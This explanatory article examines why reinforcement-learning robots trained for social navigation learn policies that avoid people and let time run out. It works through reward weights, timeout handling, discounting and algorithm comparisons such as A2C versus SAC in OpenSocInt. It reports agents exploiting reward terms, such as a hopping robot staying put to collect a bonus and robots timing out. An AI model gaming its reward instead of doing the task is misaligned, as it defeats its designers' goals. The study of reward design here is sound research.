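# Why robots trained to move among people can learn to avoid them and ignore the goal

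## What is a robot rewarded for when it learns to move among people?

Social navigation is the task of moving a robot to a target among people without hitting or disturbing them. Early examples were the robots RHINO and MINERVA, which guided museum visitors in Germany and the United States, respectively, in the late 1990s. Much recent research uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns how to move by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) surveys more than 100 such systems. Many perform well in simulation, but training has also produced people-avoiding policies, which keep clear of people and let time run out without reaching the target. Explaining how this can happen requires knowing what the robot is rewarded for.

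Most of what follows uses one example, a set-up that Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues used in *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025). A robot has 50 seconds to cross a round space 14 metres wide in which five people are walking. The robot and the people are discs with a radius of 0.3 metres and a top speed of one metre per second. Each starts on the edge and heads for the opposite point.

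### Observation, action and return

In this simulator, the robot receives an observation four times a second, consisting of each person's position, velocity and size, and its own position, velocity and target. Other simulators offer something closer to raw sensor data. *OpenSocInt* (Sanchez, Reinke and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can supply distances in every direction, as a laser scanner would, or a small grid map of the occupied space around the robot.

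The robot responds with an action, which here is a velocity. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses 80 actions, with five speeds in each of 16 directions. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action.

After every action the simulator issues a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. One attempt at the crossing, from start to finish, is an episode. Training aims to raise the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

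G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With the discounting that Van Der Meer and colleagues use, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value for each second of delay. The robot needs about 14 seconds to cross at full speed, so an arrival reward of 1 is worth only about 0.23 at the start, or 0.12 if the crossing takes 20 seconds. Returns in published results are small for the same reason. One policy that Chen and colleagues trained reached the target in every test, after 10.55 seconds on average, but its average return was only 0.338.

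### How an episode ends

An episode can end when the robot arrives at its goal, collides, or times out because it reaches the step limit first. In the example, the limit is 200 steps. Some papers, including *OpenSocInt*, call an episode that times out "truncated".

Each run ends in success, a collision or a timeout, so the timeout rate is 100% minus the success and collision rates. An older method that Chen and colleagues tested for comparison had 95% success and 3% collisions, which leaves 2% timeouts. Readers often have to do this subtraction themselves. Kabir and Mysorewala found that 65% of the surveyed papers reported success rates and 57% reported collision rates, but only 11.7% reported timeout rates.

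Arrival and collision are true endings, after which no further reward can follow, but a robot that runs out of time could have carried on. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, explains that the learning program sets the value of the future to zero after a true ending, but should use its own estimate of that value after a timeout. Suppose time runs out at step 200, with the robot two metres from its target and nobody in the way. A program that treats the timeout as a true ending will learn that no reward follows from this promising position.

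Sometimes, however, the deadline is part of the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that the robot should then observe how much time remains, because the same position is worth less with two seconds left than with forty. If the limit serves only to restart training more often, they argue that the program should estimate the rewards that would come after it. When they trained a simulated hopping robot this second way, in episodes of 200 steps, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. In the example of the five walkers, arriving within 50 seconds is part of the task, but the robot's observations don't include the time remaining.

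### What the reward pays for

Most rewards in social navigation are versions of one sum. For step t it can be written as

rₜ = A·[arrival] − C·[collision] − c + k·(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − w·max(0, D − hₜ)

where a square bracket equals 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 if it does not.

The arrival reward A defines the goal, and the collision penalty C is meant to make the robot go around people. The step penalty c subtracts a small amount at every step to discourage dawdling. The progress reward adds k for each metre by which the distance d to the target shrinks, and subtracts the same amount for each metre the robot retreats. It is meant to guide learning long before the robot first reaches the target by chance. Adding this kind of guidance to the rewards that define the task is called reward shaping.

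The last term is the personal-space penalty, where h is the gap between the robot and the nearest person and D is the discomfort distance, 0.2 metres in the example. The penalty is zero when h is greater than D and grows as h shrinks below D, at a rate set by the weight w.

Kabir and Mysorewala report that all the works they surveyed include reward terms for arrival, collisions and personal space, while only some add terms for steps, time or progress. Chen and colleagues used only the three common terms, with 1 for arrival, −0.25 for a collision and up to −0.1 per step for crowding someone. They dropped the personal-space penalty in one of their two test settings. Newer rewards tend to have more terms. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) raises the penalty for hitting a person to 0.5, sets a separate penalty of 0.05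 for hitting an obstacle, and adds a progress reward and a small penalty for sharp turns. *KinematicRL* (2026) adds a small time penalty to the three common terms.

The formula has no separate term for a timeout, but some designers add one. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) penalizes a timeout less than actively running into a pedestrian or hitting an obstacle, but more than a contact classed as passive. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) adjusts the reward at a timeout or collision according to how close the robot got to the goal, so that the robot can still learn something from a failed attempt.

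Since all the terms are added together, a gain on one can offset a loss on another. The following example is calculated from the reward used by Van Der Meer and colleagues, not taken from their measurements. Suppose the straight route takes the robot within 0.1 metres of a person for two seconds, halfway across. Each of the eight steps in those two seconds subtracts 0.0125, and the discounted return for the crossing is about 0.18. A detour that disturbs nobody but takes four seconds longer returns 0.15, so the straight route has the higher return. If the detour takes only two extra seconds, it returns about 0.19 and is the better choice. Doubling the weight on personal space lowers the straight route's return to about 0.13, which is less than the return from even the longer detour.

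The weights therefore set the trade-off between a person's comfort and the robot's time, whether or not the designer has worked it out. This trade-off can be strange. In the formula that Chen and colleagues print, the penalty for a gap of 0.1 metres is 0.05 at each step, so eight such steps add up to a penalty of 0.4 before discounting. The penalty for hitting the person is 0.25, and the robot also loses whatever it would have earned by reaching its goal.

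### How the policy learns from the reward

The reward scores behaviour, and an algorithm has to turn those scores into a policy. Chen and colleagues and Van Der Meer and colleagues trained a network to estimate the value of a situation, meaning the return to expect from it. Their robots then choose the action with the best combination of immediate reward and value of the next situation. Both groups trained the network first on 3,000 demonstration episodes and then on 10,000 episodes of trial and error.

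Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates the expected return. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) explain that the learning signal is the "advantage", the amount by which an action turned out better or worse than the critic's estimate. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely.

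The algorithms also differ in the experience they learn from. "On-policy" algorithms use only experience collected with the current policy, then discard it. "Off-policy" algorithms store experience and reuse it, including steps taken under much older policies. According to *Algorithms*, part of OpenAI's teaching material, on-policy learning is more stable, while off-policy learning needs fewer steps in the simulator but can be brittle.

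Five actor-critic algorithms matter for the rest of the subject.

- A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, is the plainest of them and learns from fresh experience. It is a synchronous version of A3C, the method that Mnih and colleagues introduced, in which many copies of the robot practise in parallel. They also added a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, which they found discouraged the policy from settling too early on a poor solution.
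- PPO, or proximal policy optimization, also uses fresh experience but limits how far each update can move the policy. In a typical setting it ignores any gain from changing an action's probability by more than 20%. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tried this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1: the average was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.
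- DDPG, or deep deterministic policy gradient, learns from stored experience, and its policy gives one definite action for each observation. The actor shifts towards whatever the critic rates more highly. Errors in the critic can therefore pass straight into the policy, often as overestimated values and unstable learning, as *HypEMBER* (2026) explains.
- TD3, which *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced, is DDPG with corrections for that problem. It keeps two critics and trusts the lower estimate. It also updates the actor less often than the critics.
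- SAC, or soft actor-critic, is another descendant of DDPG and also reuses stored experience. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a companion page on the kinds of algorithms, singles out its random choice of actions and its use of entropy regularization, which amounts to extra credit for keeping that choice varied.

### How the simulated people move

A robot cannot practise thousands of collisions on real pedestrians, so the five walkers are programs too. Two models dominate.

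The social force model treats a person as a particle. One force pulls the person towards a destination, and others, which weaken quickly with distance, push people apart. A later variant, the headed social force model, also accounts for the direction a person faces, which limits sideways and backward movement.

At each moment, ORCA, short for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision within a set time, then picks the remaining one closest to the person's preferred velocity. It assumes that everyone else does their share of the avoiding.

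In either model, the designer also decides whether the people react to the robot, which matters a great deal. When Chen and colleagues used ORCA to control the robot itself, among people who reacted to it, the robot succeeded in 99% of tests. When they made it invisible to the people, it succeeded in only 43% and collided in the other 57%. They attributed the drop to ORCA's assumption that both sides help avoid collisions, which no longer held. Their own learned policy, trained for this situation, still reached the target every time.

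Van Der Meer and colleagues kept the robot invisible to people during training, because the task is too easy when people step aside, and made it visible for testing. Sanchez and colleagues had another reason to make their simulated people ignore the robot: in preliminary experiments, it had learned to push people away and drive straight to its goal. Simulations in which people ignore the robot are less realistic. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022) assumes that people never react to the robot and acknowledges that the assumption does not hold.

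The training crowd also affects how much room the robot learns to leave people. Van Der Meer and colleagues trained some policies in a dense stream of people walking against the robot and others in the round space. When tested in the round space, the policies from the dense stream kept farther from people and sometimes ran out of time as a result.

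## What happened when four learning algorithms were given the same task?

The phrase "people-avoiding" policy comes from an experiment that Sanchez and colleagues published in January 2026. They trained robots with A2C, DDPG, TD3 and SAC in their simulator, OpenSocInt, using the same reward and kind of observation. SAC learned to reach the target, while A2C learned to let time run out in almost every episode. The comparison takes up one paragraph of a short paper meant mainly to present the software, and it omits several details that would help explain the result.

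### The simulator and what the robot observes

OpenSocInt tracks the robot, the people, any furniture, and the direction and distance of the robot's target. The people follow a version of the social force model with only two forces: a push away from other people, and a pull towards the destination that grows with distance up to a maximum of 1. They do not react to the robot.

The paper does not specify which kind of scene the four algorithms trained in. The front page of the public code, also by Sanchez and colleagues, shows several. In one, five people and the robot start in a circle and head for the opposite side. In others, everyone has a random start and a random target, with or without furniture. Another has furniture but no people.

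All four algorithms received the simulator's occupancy grid, a map in which each cell is 1 if something occupies it and 0 if it is free. In Sanchez and colleagues' example, the map covers 6 by 6 metres in 10-centimetre cells, which makes 3,600 cells. Unlike a laser scan, it includes objects hidden behind others. However, a single grid does not show which way a person is walking, or whether an occupied cell contains a person or a chair.

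The robot also receives its target's position relative to itself, so missing this information does not explain why the A2C robot timed out. For all four algorithms, a neural network of the same design condenses the grid, combines it with the target's position and passes the result to the learning algorithm.

### The reward

The robot receives a reward of 500 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 500 for a collision. Chen and colleagues used a collision penalty only a quarter the size of their arrival reward. At all other steps, the robot receives the sum of three terms, with weights of −5 for the step itself, 10 for goal direction and −100 for social repulsion. There is no separate penalty for a timeout.

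The goal-direction and social terms are based on the two forces that move the simulated people. A force has a direction, so it must be converted into a single number to serve as a reward, and Sanchez and colleagues do not explain how they do this. The choice could matter a lot for the goal term. If the term measures how well the robot's movement lines up with the pull of the target, it works like a progress reward. If it measures only the strength of the pull, the robot earns more by staying far from the target.

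The social term is also hard to interpret without its formula. If the repulsive force has a maximum of 1, like the pull towards the goal, five steps at that maximum would add up to the same penalty as a collision.

### Training and testing

Each robot trained for 700 episodes. After every 50, Sanchez and colleagues tested it on 20 separate episodes and recorded how many ended in arrival, collision or timeout. They repeated the procedure five times for each setting, giving 280 test episodes per run and 1,400 per setting. Their graphs show the mean and standard deviation over a sliding window of ten test episodes.

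This is a short training period. Chen and colleagues and Van Der Meer and colleagues used 10,000 episodes, not counting demonstrations. If OpenSocInt had the 200-step limit of Van Der Meer's simulator, 700 episodes would provide at most 140,000 steps of experience. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), a comparison on a different task, the control of a two-armed space robot, reports that SAC needed a median of 1.6 million steps to reach 80% success and that PPO did not reach it in 4 million.

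### The four outcomes

With A2C, the share of test episodes that timed out rose to nearly 100%, while arrivals and collisions quickly fell to about zero. Sanchez and colleagues write that A2C "could be considered as learning a 'people-avoiding' policy, regardless of the goal".

DDPG behaved similarly, except that it sometimes reached the target.

They describe TD3's behaviour as "almost random". It reached the target in most episodes, though many others ended in a collision or a timeout. A robot moving at random would seldom find a target across a room, so TD3 must have learned something about the task. It also reached the target far more often than A2C did.

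SAC did best. Its collisions fell quickly, it almost never timed out, and it reached the target in most episodes from early in training.

Timeouts also appeared in another of the group's experiments, which compared a robot that used only the occupancy grid, one that used only simulated laser distances, and one that used both. Both single-input robots had sporadic rises in timeouts at different points in training. The robot with both inputs had no such rises, and its results varied much less. Sanchez and colleagues do not name the algorithm they used. It was probably SAC, since they describe the final performance with the grid as excellent, and SAC was the only one of the four to do that well with it.

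These rises may involve few episodes, since in one run a single timeout adds ten percentage points to the rate for a ten-episode window. Even so, they suggest that a robot that usually reaches its target can go through periods of timing out, and that testing it during one of these periods would make it look worse than it is.

### Does the reward charge for each step or pay for it?

The paper's text describes the step term as a penalty for unnecessary steps, but the printed formula puts a minus sign in front of the step weight, which is already −5. Read literally, the formula gives the robot 5 points for every step it takes.

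This is probably a slip in the paper. The weights for collisions and social repulsion are also negative, and the formula adds those terms without another minus sign. If the step term followed the same convention, it would subtract 5. The front page of the code that Sanchez and colleagues released explains how to start training and what each folder contains, but it doesn't give the sign of the step term, the step limit or the discount factor.

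A simple calculation shows why all three matter. Suppose an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the robot can arrive at step 60, collide at step 20 or keep out of trouble until time runs out. Leaving aside the goal-direction and social terms, and counting nothing after the timeout, the returns would be:

| Outcome | −5 per step, no discounting | +5 per step, no discounting | −5 per step, γ = 0.99 | +5 per step, γ = 0.99 |
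|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arrival at step 60 | 205 | 795 | 53 | 500 |
| Collision at step 20 | −595 | −405 | −500 | −326 |
| Timeout at step 200 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −433 | 433 |

Without discounting, timing out is the worst of the three outcomes if the reward per step is −5, worse even than an early collision. If it is +5, timing out is the best outcome, and A2C found the policy that earns the most reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, arrival scores highest and collision lowest whichever sign is correct, but with +5, arrival beats a timeout by only 67 points.

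The results do not show which column applies. SAC's arrivals would be expected if reaching the target earned the most reward, and A2C's timeouts if surviving did. Both algorithms trained on the same reward, so at least one probably settled on a policy that was not the best available.

Sanchez and colleagues report only how episodes ended. The average return of each trained policy would help to distinguish between two possible problems, which need different remedies. If A2C's return was lower than SAC's, A2C failed to find a policy that the reward favoured, and if it was higher, the reward itself was at fault.

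### Was it the algorithm?

The difference between A2C and SAC is unlikely to be luck. Over five runs each, the mean timeout rate was close to 100% for A2C and close to zero for SAC. A mean that close to either limit is possible only if all five runs were close to it too, so every A2C run must have timed out more often than every SAC run. If the algorithm made no difference, the two groups would separate this completely in only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, a probability of about 0.008.

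TD3 is harder to judge because its average could hide large differences between runs. Perhaps all five robots were unreliable, or perhaps three learned the task well and two did not. Results for each run would show which. *PPO vs. SAC* reports such results for the two algorithms it compares. SAC succeeded in 84, 85, 69, 72 and 83% of episodes in its five runs, and PPO in 10, 1, 3, 14 and 9%.

Even if luck is ruled out, A2C may have done badly because of its settings rather than the algorithm itself. Each algorithm has its own settings, such as how large a change each update makes, and Sanchez and colleagues don't report them or explain how they chose them. Two members of the team had met this problem in earlier work on social robots. In *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics*, Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke (2022) found that the best settings for SAC depended strongly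 on the task, and that no single set seemed to work best for all of them. OpenSocInt therefore compares four algorithms as one group configured them, after a short period of training.

Other experiments give different rankings. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, PPO succeeded about 95% of the time, SAC 88%, and TQC, a relative of SAC, 82%. Timeouts were negligible for all three. PPO discards old experience just as A2C does, so discarding it is not enough on its own to make a robot time out.

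A2C can also fail in the opposite way, by colliding too often. *Socially-Aware Robot Navigation Enhanced by Bidirectional Natural Language Conversations* (2024) used it as a baseline in a simulator where pedestrians could respond to the robot's requests to move aside. In one scene, A2C reached the target in 14% of episodes and collided in 77%, which leaves at most 9% for timeouts. A2C evidently does not always learn to avoid people. The task, the reward and the details of training all affect what it learns, and the OpenSocInt experiment did not test A2C with different versions of any of these.

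### Was the robot avoiding people, and did it ignore the goal?

The description "people-avoiding" is a reasonable inference from the rates of arrival, collision and timeout, but the same rates would fit several kinds of behaviour. The robot might keep moving out of people's way, wait in a quiet corner, circle, or approach the target and stop just short of it.

Because the simulated people don't react to the robot, they would walk into it if it stopped in a busy place. The A2C robot had almost no collisions, so it must have either moved out of people's way or found somewhere they seldom went, which would take much less skill. The collision rate also includes collisions with furniture, so if the scene contained furniture, the robot may have learned to stay away from objects in general.

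"Regardless of the goal" is a stronger claim. Testing it would require moving the target while keeping everything else the same and checking whether the robot's path changed, and the researchers report no such test. A robot that heads for its target but always gives up when someone crosses in front of it would also time out, but its path would depend on where the target was.

Robots with the same outcome rates can behave very differently, even when they succeed. In a demonstration on the front page of the code, Sanchez and colleagues compared five trained policies on a task where a robot has to find its way around doors that may be on either side. Two turned the right way immediately, while the other three went the wrong way first and then turned back. If all five eventually reached the target, their success rates would be identical.

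### What happens when the weights change

All four algorithms trained with the same reward weights, so the experiment cannot show whether A2C would have reached the target with, for example, a smaller penalty for collisions. The closest thing to that comparison is earlier work by Ballou and colleagues. They used a different simulator and method but a similar task, in which a robot had to cross a 15 by 10 metre room without disturbing five people.

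Their reward was a weighted average of five terms, for closeness to the target, collisions, distance from people, how noticeable the robot was to people, and speed in front of them. They used SAC to train a single policy on 100 different sets of weights. The policy could adapt its behaviour to a new set after only 200 steps of observation.

Ballou and colleagues then plotted the robot's path under four sets of weights. When only closeness to the target counted, the robot bumped into people twice and had trouble getting there. With more weight on the speed term, it had better control and reached the target. When they put more weight on distance from people and on being unobtrusive, the robot avoided people even when this meant failing to reach the target.

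This evidence is limited because it consists of example paths without success rates. But it shows avoidance appearing under SAC, the algorithm that did best in OpenSocInt, after a change in the reward. The formula for the distance term suggests why. The term is negative when the robot is inside a person's comfort zone, zero at the edge, and increasingly positive beyond it. With enough weight on that term, a robot can get more reward by staying far from everyone than by approaching a target that people are walking past.

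## When does the reward itself favour avoiding people over reaching the goal?

The robot that Ballou and colleagues trained stopped reaching its target when the reward put enough weight on distance from people. A reward favours this outcome when trying for the target has a lower expected return than staying out of everyone's way. How often an attempt must succeed to be worth making depends on the returns from reaching the target, from trying and failing, and from avoiding people. These are easy to estimate for many published rewards. The break-even values that follow are calculated from published weights and have not been measured in experiments.

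### The break-even success probability

Suppose a robot has two options. It can keep clear of everyone until time runs out, for a return of G_avoid. Or it can head for the target, where it arrives with probability p, for a return of G_arrive, and otherwise collides, for a return of G_collide. The expected return of trying is

p · G_arrive + (1 − p) · G_collide

This exceeds G_avoid when p is greater than

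p* = (G_avoid − G_collide) / (G_arrive − G_collide)

which is the break-even success probability. If it is 0.2, trying is the better option even when almost four attempts in five end in a collision. If it is above 1, avoiding people returns more than a guaranteed safe arrival. If it is below 0, even a certain collision returns more than avoiding people.

Real attempts to reach the goal can also time out. If a timeout returns about as much reward as avoidance, it doesn't affect the comparison, and the number to compare with p* is the share of arrivals among episodes that end in arrival or collision. For a policy with 30% arrivals, 10% collisions and 60% timeouts, that share is 0.75.

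The formula compares only two policies, and a robot has others. It could wait at the edge of the room and cross when a gap opens, which might be much safer than crossing at once. So avoiding people until the time limit may not be the best policy even when the success rate is below p*, and it is never the best when the rate is above p*.

### Rewards for the ending alone

The simplest case is a reward that depends only on how the episode ends. De Moraes, Kich and colleagues (2023) used one in *Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional Sensing Mapless Navigation* to train a small wheeled robot to find targets among fixed obstacles. The robot received 200 for arriving, −20 for colliding and 0 if it had done neither after 500 steps. An attempt that ends in either arrival or collision has the same expected reward as staying still when the probability of arriving is 20/220,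 or about 0.09.

Rewards for moving among people are slightly stricter. Chen and colleagues used 1 for arrival and −0.25 for a collision, which gives a break-even probability of 0.2. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) uses the same values, with a limit of 30 seconds. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* doubles the penalty for hitting a person, which raises the break-even probability to 0.33. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, use 10 for arrival and −10 for a collision. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, penalize a timeout as heavily as a collision.

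| Reward | Arrival | Collision | Timeout | Break-even probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| de Moraes and colleagues | 200 | −20 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Soualhi and colleagues | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Malmir and colleagues | 50 | −50 | −50 | 0 |

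None of these endings would make avoidance the best choice for a competent robot. The robots that de Moraes and colleagues trained reached the target in 89 to 100% of tests, and the policy that Chen and colleagues trained reached it every time.

Several of these rewards also give points for progress, which lowers the break-even probability further. Soualhi and colleagues add 1 for every metre gained. If the target is eight metres away and a collision happens halfway, arrival returns 18, a collision returns −6, and the break-even probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This assumes the avoiding robot makes no progress. If it instead stops two metres from the target, it collects 6 of the 8 progress points, and the break-even probability returns to 0.5.

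When a timeout earns 0, the break-even probability of arrival is C/(A + C), where A is the arrival reward and C is the collision penalty. Raising C moves this probability closer to 1, but it always stays below 1. So if the robot can learn a completely safe way to the target, no collision penalty is large enough to make avoiding people the better policy. Only a penalty that also applies to successful crossings can do that.

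The equal penalties in *TASC* have the opposite effect. A timeout is penalised as heavily as a collision, so the robot loses nothing by risking a collision to avoid a timeout. In 30,000 simulated test episodes, it timed out less than 0.5% of the time at every crowd size. It hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five people and 17.4% with ten. Malmir and colleagues see a trade-off between continued progress and safety, but they removed and retested the robot's estimate of time to collision rather than the timeout penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much that penalty contributed to the low timeout rate or the collisions.

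### How much risk should a reward accept?

A robot is dangerous if it tries for its target when two attempts in three will hit someone. The same problem is common in research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops the test used here and calls the break-even probability an "indifference point".

They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. For nine of those, they could estimate the return of three trips: one where the car reaches its destination, one where it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked. They added up the rewards without discounting because they held that discounting helps an algorithm learn but is not part of the task.

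The first test only compared the scores each reward gave to a trip that ends in a crash and to staying parked. It was based on the assumption that anyone with a stake would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. For those seven, the break-even probability is below zero, so they have the opposite of the people-avoiding problem.

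In the second test, Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and staying parked earn equal reward. They compared these distances with estimates for drivers in the United States. For all nine rewards, the distance was shorter than the estimate for legally drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would score at least as well by driving as by staying parked. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world standards.

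Their conversion also works for a robot crossing a room. If a successful trip has length L and a collision happens halfway, the robot breaks even when it travels L · (p*/(1 − p*) + ½) per collision, where p* is the break-even probability. For a 14-metre crossing, a break-even probability of 0.33 corresponds to one collision every 14 metres. To require a kilometre between collisions, the designer would have to raise the break-even probability to 0.986 by setting the collision penalty to about 71 times the arrival reward.

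The robot in *TASC* hits someone in 4.5% of its crossings among five people, so it falls short of that. Under so strict a reward, it would score higher by staying out of the way than by crossing as it does now. That would be sensible, just as people sometimes decide not to drive in severe weather. When a policy avoids people because the robot isn't yet safe enough to move among them, the problem may be the robot's skill rather than the reward.

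Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a heavy collision penalty might teach the algorithm, correctly, that its current policy is too dangerous, and leave it stuck in the habit of not moving. They accept that this can happen, and that a penalty's effect depends on how well the policy already drives. But they think the reward describes the task and should not become more lenient because the learner is still bad at it.

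### Costs along the way

The OpenSocInt reward, under which A2C learned to time out, charges the robot at every step as well as at the end. A calculation has to fill in the details that Sanchez and colleagues leave out. Suppose that:

- an episode lasts at most 100 steps, with 5 points subtracted for each
- a successful robot arrives after 50 steps, and an unsuccessful one collides after 25
- the social cost of colliding is half that of the whole route, and the avoiding robot pays none
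- there is no discounting, and at first no goal-direction term.

Avoiding people then returns −500. Reaching the goal returns 500 − 250 = 250, minus the social cost of the route. A collision returns −500 − 125 = −625, minus half that social cost.

| Social cost of the whole route | Goal-direction term | Return for arrival | Return for collision | Break-even probability |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
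| 0 | none | 250 | −625 | 0.14 |
| 500 | none | −250 | −875 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | none | −750 | −1,125 | above 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 per step | −250 | −875 | 0.60 |

With a social penalty of 1,000, avoiding people is the better policy even if the robot is certain to arrive. The threshold is 750, which corresponds to an average repulsion of only 0.15 over the 50 steps because the social term has a weight of 100. In the last row, the robot earns 10 points per step for heading towards its target, which makes an attempt worthwhile again if it succeeds more than 60% of the time.

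These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the limit is 200 steps, a robot that avoids people loses 1,000 points instead of 500. The break-even probability then drops to 0.33 for the third row and below zero for the second. The avoiding robot may also incur social penalties, since the simulated people ignore it and may walk up to it. If these penalties exceed 250 points, heading for the goal becomes the better option in the third row too, provided the robot is certain to arrive.

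The robot may instead gain a net 5 points per step. This would happen if the goal-direction term measures only the strength of the target's pull, or if the printed sign of the step term is correct and there is no goal-direction term. In both cases, the break-even probability is 0.78 when there is no social cost, and avoiding people scores higher than a guaranteed arrival once the social cost of the route exceeds 250.

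The published weights therefore don't determine whether the reward strongly favours reaching the target or favours avoiding people. SAC's success shows that a robot could reach the target under this reward, but not how large the total social penalties were along the way.

### Penalties that grow with the crowd

Rewards also differ in how they count several people at once. The reward in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (Pohland, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty for every person closer than the discomfort distance. It also gives 1 for arriving and −0.25 for colliding. If each person the robot passes adds a penalty of 0.1, and the robot incurs half of the total before a collision, the break-even probability of arriving is 0.25 with one person and 0.43 with four. With ten people it reaches 1, because the penalties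 cancel the whole arrival reward.

The same reward can therefore favour crossing a room when it is quiet and staying out when it is busy. That may be what the designer wants, since a person might also wait for a crowd to thin out. But if every training episode has a dense crowd, the robot may never encounter a situation where crossing is worthwhile.

Some rewards limit how much the penalty grows with the crowd. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* penalizes the robot only for the nearest person. *SINRL* (2025) averages the penalties for the people within a set radius. Soualhi and colleagues add up the discomfort of all the people the robot can detect, then compress the sum x to 1 − e⁻ˣ, so tripling the sum from 1 to 3 raises the result only from 0.63 to 0.95. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) scales the penalty down as the crowd gets denser.

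A penalty that counts only the nearest person can still add up, because a robot in a crowd spends more of its trip close to somebody. The length of the trip limits this total, no matter how many people are nearby.

### What discounting does

Discounting usually works against the attempt, because collisions tend to come before arrivals. If only the endings count and a timeout returns 0, the break-even probability becomes

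p* = C / (A · γⁿ + C)

where n is the number of steps between the moment of a collision and the moment at which the robot would otherwise have arrived.

In the earlier example of a 14-second crossing, a collision halfway would come seven seconds before the robot could arrive. If rewards lose a tenth of their value per second, the arrival reward counts for only 0.48 of its full value relative to the collision penalty. With a reward of 1 for arriving, the break-even probability rises from 0.2 to 0.34 if a collision scores −0.25, and from 0.33 to 0.51 if it scores −0.5.

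How often the discount is applied matters even more. Some simulators apply a discount factor of 0.9 once per second and others once per step. Applying it at every quarter-second step reduces the value of the same arrival to only 0.05 and raises the two break-even probabilities to 0.83 and 0.91. A robot that arrived safely in four crossings out of five would then do better to keep away. A published discount factor is therefore hard to interpret without the length of a step. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one thoroughly described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode.

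Discounting also reduces the penalty for wasting time. In the OpenSocInt example, a discount factor of 0.99 per step shrinks the penalty for 100 steps of avoidance from 500 to 317. If there is no social penalty, this raises the break-even probability from 0.14 to 0.30.

### What happens when time runs out

That last figure assumes that no rewards follow a timeout. It changes if the learning program estimates the later rewards, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for some tasks. With a penalty of 5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that avoids people forever has a return of −500. A collision in the same example also gives a return of −500, once the discounted step penalties are included. The break-even probability therefore falls from 0.30 to 0, and avoiding people never gives a higher return than trying to reach the goal.

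Estimating the future after a timeout helps when delay loses points, but it makes matters worse if each step earns 5 points, as in the printed OpenSocInt formula. Avoiding people forever is then worth 500 points, the same as a certain arrival, so the break-even probability of reaching the goal is 1.

Pardo and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated hopping robot that earned a bonus for staying upright and rewards for moving forward. When they trained it with PPO, without discounting and without showing it the time remaining, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. A version that could observe the time remaining learned to hop forward and throw itself ahead just before the end. Staying in place was therefore not the best policy available, although it still earned some reward.

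If the deadline is a real part of the task, avoidance can become the right choice late in an episode. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and the episode ends after three steps. A learner that observed the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put, which was optimal. A learner that did not observe the remaining time always set off, even when it could not arrive in time. A third, trained to estimate the rewards beyond the time limit, always headed for the larger goal.

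A robot among people faces the same choice when it is ten metres from its target with two seconds left. It can no longer arrive in time, so moving towards the crowd only adds risk.

The remaining time also affects how much risk is worth taking. In another example, a car stuck in a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time, with no risk of a collision. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a collision. When trained with PPO, a car that observed the time learned to adjust its overtaking to the time left and the distance to the exit. Cars without that information learned various poorer strategies, depending on the random numbers at the start of training.

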